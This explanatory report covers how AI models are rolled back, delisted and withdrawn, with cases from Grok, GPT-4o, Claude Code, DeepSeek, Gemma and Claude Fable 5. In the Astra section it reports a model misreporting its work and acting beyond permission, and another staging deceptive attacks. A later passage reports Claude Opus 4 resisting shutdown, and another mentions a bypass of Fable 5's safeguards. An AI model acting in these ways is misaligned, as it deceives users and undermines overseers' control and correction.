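Some observers doubted that the instructions were the whole cause. Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, noted that editing instructions is generally not enough to change a model's personality so completely. Others had speculated that xAI had trained the model on deliberately provocative posts. Engadget reported that Grok made some of its Nazi references without prompting, which is hard to explain as Grok repeating what users had written.

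Both explanations could be partly right, since instructions can bring out a tendency that a model acquired in training. In that case, deleting the instructions would stop the replies but leave the tendency in the weights, and another careless edit to the instructions could bring it out again. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders can check them for bad lines but can learn little from them about the training.

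### Three reversals in Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic needed much longer to undo three changes to Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. The faults made the agent worse at its work and did not make it dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
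| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

None of these changes altered the weights, and API customers were unaffected. Anthropic could reverse the changes easily once it had identified them. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Overlapping staged releases can cause the same problem.

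Anthropic made the first change deliberately and first responded to complaints by making the setting easier to find. Most users still kept the default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change. The second change introduced a bug that human and automated reviews and several kinds of test missed. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the third change. Staff later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one line at a time. One test showed that a line had reduced performance by 3%, and they removed it.

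Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also go through a waiting period and a gradual release. More Anthropic staff will use the public version, so that they encounter the same faults as the public. AI may also help find bugs. Given the faulty code and enough context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug in the second change, which the older Opus 4.6 had missed.

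### Who can order a rollback

OpenAI doesn't name the person or team that ordered the GPT-4o rollback in either of its accounts. xAI and Anthropic also attribute their decisions only to the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an engineer on duty could have acted alone or had to wait for an executive. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written response plan, which would settle in advance who can order a rollback.

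More is public about employees who changed a live model without approval. In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped showing results that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed Grok's instructions without approval. In May, another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Both times, X users noticed first. xAI then promised constant monitoring and tighter control over edits, but the July update still got through, this time via other software.

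These incidents suggest that a new version or instruction should need approval from several people, because any of them might catch a mistake. Restoring a version that has already passed review is less risky, so a much smaller group could have the authority to do it, including at night.

Public safety frameworks don't necessarily settle such details. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, covers its response to safety incidents. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. A commitment to respond to incidents is weaker than a commitment to roll back once a fault passes a stated threshold, because the company can choose a milder response. The promise to preserve old weights is more specific, and it guarantees that there will be an earlier version to roll back to.

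O'Brien and colleagues write that a developer may delay a correction because of reputational and legal risks, as well as the fear of losing customers. A company can avoid most of these risks if it finds the fault before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new version was expected to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

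GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it had also become less prone to laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it gets difficult (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

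This was the kind of decision OpenAI had promised in 2025, when it said deception could block a launch. It was easier in one way than the decision in April 2025, because the model had scored poorly on tests of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. In April 2025 the results were good, and OpenAI had only the testers' unease as evidence against them.

Stopping an agent before release is also better than rolling it back later, when it may already have done something irreversible. Because nobody outside OpenAI had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, no customer lost a working product. But OpenAI gave up a major launch just before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and by late November it was rolling out GPT-6.2.

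### The developer as judge of its own product

Many observers welcomed the cancellation but objected that OpenAI had made the decision alone. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit but argued that no private company should decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, because developers profit from having the best model on the market and a competitor may take advantage of any delay. Jackson also thought OpenAI had given outsiders reason to distrust it, since the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

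In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to establish how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

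The developer still has to be able to roll back a model itself, because it knows the model best and controls the computers that run it. The objection to relying on the developer is strongest when it decides to go ahead despite warnings, as OpenAI did in April 2025 despite its testers' unease. An outside body with access to the test results could challenge such a decision without slowing down a developer that wants to stop.

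A second problem is that the earlier version may have the same fault, which outside testing can also help to detect. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. According to Jackson, GPT-6 Astra had created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

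These results show that keeping the older version was not automatically safe, though they don't show which of the two models was more dangerous. The same was true of GPT-4o. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before the April update, so the rollback restored a version that was more balanced but not necessarily sound.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

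In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Safety was one argument for the new model, although OpenAI was not responding to an emergency. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

Many users were furious. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, although Platformer dates Altman's announcement to the Sunday after the launch. Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI first restored the model for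 ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Days later it made GPT-4o available by default to all paid users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. In 402 (27%), the writer expressed a personal attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other users depended on it for work. They had spent a long time learning its quirks and building routines around its answers, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". In 93 posts, the writer expressed both kinds of dependence. People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so these figures don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general.

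Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. The study of the posts gives more weight to the complaints about work and emphasises that users had no say in the change. Both interpretations can be correct, because the posts came from people with different needs.

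The attachment may itself be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This would make sycophancy unusually hard to correct, because users who enjoy it would favor the model in tests before release and oppose a rollback afterwards. In April 2025, users' approval helped a flattering update pass its A/B test. That August, OpenAI brought back a model in response to users' protests, even though it considered the model worse for emotional reliance.

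Models may resist replacement too. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down when the test left it no other option. Anthropic cites this behavior, along with the downsides for users, as a reason to handle retirements carefully.

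### Notice periods and fallback models

Developers can respond to users' dependence on a model by giving them advance notice of its removal and an alternative. OpenAI did more of this when it retired GPT-4o for good. OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It had already changed the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to complaints and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

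This time OpenAI went through with the retirement. The notice may have helped, but few people still used the model, with only 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Applied to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, that percentage would still mean about half a million people. More people probably wanted the model than used it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers.

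OpenAI gave some customers extra time to switch models. ChatGPT Enterprise customers kept some GPT-5 models until 19 February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Companies and universities that rely on an older model can turn on access to selected ones for a limited period, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. They can use this period to test a replacement and adapt their software.

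Advance notice doesn't remove users' sense of loss when a model is retired. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while its replacement, GPT-6.2, was already becoming available. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users still called the change "painful" and complained that the new model was worse.

A notice period has a more serious drawback when a version is dangerous, because the harm continues until the period ends. At 200 harmful interactions an hour, 15 days' notice would allow another 72,000. In an emergency, the developer therefore needs a fallback model, ideally one that customers have already tested with their own software. The fallback arrangements also have to address the particular fault. For example, if a model harms people by making them emotionally dependent on it, letting its most devoted users keep it would continue the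 harm to those most at risk.

A developer can instead choose who keeps access. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its app and offered API access on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did so because many users and researchers valued the model, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. With a harmful version, a developer could offer only API access on request, so that researchers could study the fault after everyone else had moved to another model.

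## Removal from app stores and model repositories

Most people install phone apps from Apple's App Store or Google's Play Store, and either company can stop distributing an AI app even if its developer sees nothing wrong with it. Websites that host model weights can likewise remove models that developers publish there. But removing an app from a store blocks only one way to reach the model, and a repository can delete only the copy on its own computers.

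### What a store can do

Google's *Enforcement Process* lists the measures that the Play Store can take. They affect new and existing users differently:

| Measure | New users | People who already have the app |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of an update | Get the previous version | Keep the previous version |
| Limited visibility | Need a direct link to find the app | Notice no change |
| Limited regions | Cannot download it in some countries | Keep it in those countries but get no updates |
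| Removal | Cannot download it | Keep it, but may be unable to buy anything in it |
| Suspension | Cannot download it | Keep it, but cannot buy anything in it |
| Account termination | Cannot download any of the developer's apps | Cannot buy anything in any of them |

A removed app can return with its ratings and users once the developer submits a version that follows the rules. After a suspension, the developer has to start again with a new version and no ratings. Google also cancels future subscriptions to a removed app and does not refund past ones.

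A regional block can also stop a fix from reaching users. If the model runs on the phone, people in the blocked country keep the faulty version because the store no longer sends them updates. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still patch it for everyone.

Apple can likewise refuse an app or an update, remove an app or expel its developer. It also has some power over installed copies. Every iPhone app depends on digital certificates, which show the phone that the software comes from an approved source. Perez (2010) reported in *iPhone developer agreement published, favors Apple* that a leaked version of Apple's developer agreement let the company revoke any app's certificate at any time and delete apps from phones remotely. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Certificate Revocation Clause in Contracts* lets Apple revoke certificates whenever it reasonably judges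 this "prudent or necessary". Google's Play Protect, the malware protection built into Android, may instead tell users that an app is no longer in the store and offer to delete it, but they can keep it.

Delisted AI apps often keep working on phones that already have them. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Some of the apps disappeared from the stores, but the copies on the group's test phones still worked (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, 2026).

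When installed copies remain after an app is delisted, use falls only as people lose interest. Suppose 5% of an app's remaining users stop using it each week and nobody new can install it. After ten weeks, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original users would still be using it.

### Store rules and appeals

A store can act on a breach of its own rules without waiting for a regulator's finding or a hearing. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban pornographic material, hidden features, and services that people use mainly to bully or objectify others. Apple may also reject apps that risk physical harm, including medical apps whose accuracy it cannot validate. Many of the rules are deliberately loose. One bans anything "just plain creepy", and the guidelines repeat a judge's remark about knowing the line when one sees it.

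In the European Union and Japan, people can install iPhone apps from other marketplaces, and Apple checks those apps against a shorter list of rules than it uses for its own App Store. The February 2026 version of that list included the rules on hidden features and physical harm but not the one on pornography. An app that Apple delists for sexual content could therefore, in principle, return through another marketplace.

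Google allows one appeal against each measure and reinstates an app if it finds it made a mistake. Apple also hears appeals. A developer who has lost an account for misconduct can send Apple a written plan of improvements, and Apple may restore the account once it has confirmed the changes. In both cases, the company that made the decision also hears the appeal, whereas a suspended doctor gets a hearing before a judge.

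Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review team and wrote many of its rules, thinks the system has become unfair (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). He says the rules were deliberately vague so that reviewers could handle new kinds of app, but that this works only if the reviewer tells the developer what is wrong. One recent termination notice named no app, version or date. Shoemaker also says that a separate fraud team used to decide on such terminations, but that reviewers have issued them themselves since mid-2026. He no longer works at Apple and hears mostly from developers with a grievance, so these cases may be unusual. A mistaken termination, however, removes all of a developer's apps, including the sound ones.

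### An app and the model behind it

An app store reviews the app, but the model usually runs on a server that the store doesn't inspect. The developer can change the model without submitting an update, and many apps can use the same model.

In the spring of 2026, the Tech Transparency Project asked Grok's own app to undress women in photographs, and the app refused. It then tried Uncensored AI, an app by a Tokyo developer that sent its requests to Grok, and that app complied. According to the project's *Dangerous by Design*, the developer said they'd had "no idea" that Grok could produce such images, and tightened the settings. The app later changed its name and raised its age rating, but it still used Grok.

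If the store had removed Uncensored AI, other apps that used Grok with loose settings would have stayed available. Removing Grok's own app would have left Uncensored AI in the store and cut off users of a version that refused these requests. To find every app that depends on a faulty model, a store would have to require developers to declare which model they use and report each change.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

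In January 2025, the chatbot app from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek topped the download charts. Privacy regulators soon questioned what happened to users' data, not the model's answers. The three cases show that delistings can begin in very different ways.

In Italy, the privacy authority sent DeepSeek a request for information late on 28 January and gave it 20 days to reply. Within 24 hours, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, according to Xinhua's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025). Italy had not ordered the removal, despite that headline. DeepSeek later told the authority that it had removed the app itself, that it did not operate in Italy and that EU privacy law did not apply to it, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. The authority found these answers inadequate and ordered the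 company to stop processing Italians' data, having taken similar action against ChatGPT in 2023. The app still worked for Italians who had already installed it, according to Digital Watch's *Italy suspends DeepSeek AI app amid data protection concerns*.

South Korea's removal was more cooperative. DeepSeek paused downloads while it worked with the privacy commission, and the app left both Korean stores on the evening of Saturday 15 February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). Again, people who already had the app could keep using it (The Express Tribune, *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*, 2025). Everyone else could still use the website (ThaiCERT, *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns*, 2025).

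The app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April, after 72 days. Four days earlier, the commission had announced that DeepSeek transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched in the country (Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but accepted only part of what the commission recommended (The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Italy's quick removal of the app, by contrast, did not resolve any questions about how DeepSeek handled data.

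On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and it had no office in the EU, which makes a fine or an order hard to enforce. So on 27 June the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Such a notice requires a store to review the complaint promptly and decide what to do, but not to remove the app.

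Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that this use of the law would make Apple and Google decide complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country because of a non-binding notice while remaining lawful in another. The objection is reasonable because a store cannot inspect DeepSeek's servers and may simply remove whatever a regulator complains about. But without the stores, the Commissioner had little power over a company with no European office.

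None of these measures affected DeepSeek's open weights. That hardly mattered for this complaint, because a German company can run the weights on its own computers without sending any data to China. It would have been a serious gap if the complaint had been that the model gave dangerous answers.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

In early January 2026, people on X used Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Elon Musk had dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*), though the senators had no power to order the removal.

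X first responded by limiting image generation for non-paying users. Subscribers could still use the tool, according to *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

X and Grok both stayed in Apple's store, and neither Apple nor Google published a reply to the senators (iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*). But Apple was privately pressing the developers, according to its letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected the first fix because the changes "didn't go far enough", according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). After the next round of changes, Apple decided that X had largely solved its problem but Grok had not. It refused Grok's update, warned that it could remove the app, and approved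 a later version once Grok had "substantially improved" (Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*).

Refusing an update alone would not have stopped the images, because the previous version of the app was still on people's phones and the model ran on xAI's servers. Apple had leverage because it could threaten to remove the app, which would have lost xAI new customers. Threatening removal also left Grok available to people who used it for other purposes. But the tool stayed available while Apple and xAI exchanged drafts, and the public could not tell that anyone was enforcing the rules.

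xAI says it now monitors use in real time, filters prompts and updates its models often. The results are mixed. The Tech Transparency Project's attempts to undress women with the Grok app failed that spring, but NBC found that careful prompts could still get around the filters, although the number of such images had dropped since January (Particle.news' *Apple Quietly Threatened to Pull Musk’s Grok From App Store*).

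Some governments did not wait for the stores. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok in January.

### How well the stores police nudify apps

Apple could negotiate with Grok's well-known owner, but most nudify apps come from small developers. Four investigations in 2026 give some idea of how well delisting works against these apps.

The Tech Transparency Project investigated nudify apps three times. In January it found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, with 705 million downloads between them, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). In April it tested the top ten results for seven search terms, and in October it searched with accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy. In November, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of them disguised as language courses or fitness coaches. Investigators traced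 the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026).

| Investigation | Apps found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store | Apple said it removed 28 and later restored two. Google suspended several at first, and more than two dozen in the end |
| April | 20 of the 49 apps in Google's results, 18 of the 46 in Apple's | Google removed seven, Apple 15 |
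| October | 135 in the two stores together | Google suspended apps and restricted search terms. Apple tightened its rules |
| November | More than 400 apps and websites in one network | Apple removed 19 |

The number of removals is uncertain. In January, Apple counted 28 removals of "nudify" apps, but auditors could confirm only 24, according to Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*. Apple restored two apps after their developers revised them.

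The investigations used different methods, so they do not show whether the problem grew during the year. The apps found in October had 5.5 billion downloads, nearly eight times January's total, probably because search terms such as "AI photo editor" brought up popular general-purpose apps. Many people who downloaded those apps will never have made a nude image.

The audits show that the stores mostly reacted to outsiders. Apple and Google removed apps after journalists or campaigners sent them a list, but the next search, a few months later, found dozens more. Removal was quick once someone had identified an app. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*), and Apple removed several within days (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally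 undress anyone*).

The stores also have less reason to look for nudify apps because they take a share of the apps' earnings and sell adverts for them. In three of the April searches, the first result in Apple's store was an advert for a nudify app.

Some developers patched their apps to stay in the store. In January, Collart turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude video, but in March it rejected a similar request. DreamFace and RemakeFace also stopped producing nudes. All three apps would still put a woman in a bikini, which the auditors considered a breach of Google's rules.

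Review before release is a weak defence against deceptive developers. After installation, apps in the November network contacted a server that controlled whether users saw the innocent or the explicit version. One trigger for the explicit version seems to have been arriving through a particular advert on Meta's platforms. An Apple reviewer would have seen a language course. In October, Apple had explicitly banned "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule on hidden features, but its rules already prohibited both. Tsai argues that stricter wording doesn't address the problem, because reviewers can only catch this kind of deception after the fact.

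### Who can take a model off a repository

Developers who publish open weights usually put them on a repository such as Hugging Face, where other people can download them, adapt them and upload the results. The uploader can delete a model, hide it or make people apply for access. Anyone can report a model that breaks the site's rules, and the site's operator can disable it. Copyright owners can also demand removal under US law.

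In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. Developers have also removed their own models. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until their owners pointed them to an identical copy that other users had already uploaded.

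Runway's deletion thus inconvenienced people who relied on the official address but did little to stop anyone who wanted the model. A repository could find and remove identical files, but it would miss copies on private computers and other websites. It would also have to decide what to do about models that people have made by modifying the original. Some of these keep the fault, some have lost it through further training, and some combine several models. Removing them all would take down sound models, and testing each one could take a long time.

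### Gemma and the limits of a catalogue removal

In the autumn of 2025, people could download Google's open-weight Gemma models or try a hosted copy in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. When asked about Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, Gemma generated a fabricated accusation of sexual misconduct against her and links to news articles that did not exist.

Blackburn published a letter of complaint on Friday 31 October. Within hours, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said that Gemma was a tool for developers and that it had seen reports of other people asking the model factual questions, a use it "never intended" (TechRadar, *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*). Developers could still use the model through the API (Android Authority,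 2025, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*).

Google quickly removed Gemma from AI Studio, which made the model harder for some people to reach but did not change the model itself. If the main danger was that ordinary people would mistake Gemma for a reference work, this was a sensible response. In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) rejected Google's argument that such errors are unavoidable in language models and that removal from AI Studio was enough, and said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That figure is probably a count of downloads rather than people, since one developer may download a model many times. Even so, there were far too many copies for Google to retrieve, and any of them could repeat the accusation.

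### Why a file runs without a licence

A developer may try to withdraw open weights by ending the licence, which is a legal permission to use them. But anyone who has a copy of the weights can still run the model, because the computer does not need to contact the developer or check whether the licence is still valid.

Under some widely used licences, such as Apache 2.0, the developer cannot revoke permission to use the model from someone who keeps to the terms. Other licences let the developer end the permission if a user breaks the rules, and then require the user to delete every copy. The developer can sue a company that keeps using the model anyway, but only if the developer knows that the company has it. Large firms will usually comply because they have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous user who wants the model for fraud has little reason to comply.

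A developer could build in a technical check, for example by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved computers. But the weights would then no longer be open in the usual sense, and anyone who extracted them could run them without the check.

### Finding and replacing a withdrawn model

A company that wants to comply must first find the model. If it keeps a record of every model, version and application, this may take an afternoon. Otherwise, engineers have to search servers, laptops, backups and stored software packages.

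A company can look for exact copies of a removed model by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a different one, so the search will miss copies that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. To find those, the company needs records of which model each one came from. It also has to ask its suppliers, because software it bought may contain the model under another name.

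Replacing the model often takes longer. A new model responds differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to rewrite prompts, repeat any fine-tuning and test each application again. If a company has 40 applications and one team needs three weeks for each, the work would take 120 weeks. Four teams could finish in 30 weeks, and they could start with the applications where the fault does the most harm.

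The Republican chairs of two US House committees gave a similar warning on 20 November 2026, saying that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using the models. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

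Removing a model could plausibly take years if it is built into many suppliers' products, but would probably take less time for a company that uses it in a few places and has tested an alternative. A faulty American open model would be just as hard to remove. The chairs' proposal addresses the risk of depending on China, but to be able to withdraw a model, a company needs good records and a tested replacement, wherever the model comes from.

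### The case for open weights

Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. Open weights also let a hospital or bank keep its data on its own computers. Outside researchers can study a fault directly, even after the developer has lost interest.

Open weights also protect users against removal. Users of Fable 5 and GPT-4o lost access when the developers withdrew those models, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep a version that works for them and try to fix any faults without waiting for the developer.

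Because downloaded copies run independently of the developer, the developer cannot stop people from using a dangerous version. How much this matters depends on who is harmed by the fault. If a model gives a company's customers wrong answers, the company has its own reasons to replace it, and a public warning may be enough. If the model helps people make weapons or fake nude images, the users who cause the harm want that ability and will keep their copies. A developer that is unsure which kind of fault its model may have can offer it as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights, while a rollback is still possible.

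## US government orders to cut access to a model

A store or repository controls only its own copies and customers. A government can order the developer to cut off a served model everywhere at once, but the United States has no law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, and Anthropic had to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

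### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

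On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Events then moved quickly on Friday 12 June:

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
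| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 |

The 1 p.m. call comes from an Anthropic source and the earlier talks from an official, both speaking to Axios.

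The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. The letter did not formally order a shutdown, but the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

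### How an export-control letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A new control usually starts as a published proposal that companies can comment on.

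In an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies immediately. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from certain Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place in Anthropic's case (S&P Global, 2026).

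The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Concern about Chinese military intelligence doesn't obviously justify cutting off unrelated users in other countries, such as a hospital in Canada.

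### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a firm shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in Texas, that counts as an export to France.

The rule fits model weights fairly well, and it could cover foreign employees who work with them. Customers, however, send questions to a server and get answers back without ever seeing the weights. The rule applies only to a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The bureau also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown notes that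 all three were still on the bureau's website.

Congress also seems to have read current export controls as not covering remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

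The government has two possible replies. The first is that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, distillation should not make a conversation with a model a release either.

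The other reply is that the answers themselves are technology. If an answer contains information that someone needs to build or use a controlled cyberweapon, sending it to a foreigner may be an export. This argument is more persuasive, but it supports a control on dangerous answers, while the letter restricted the models as a whole. As Rozenshtein points out, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

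No court has ruled on the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The bureau can therefore send a similar letter about another model, and the recipient will face the same uncertainty.

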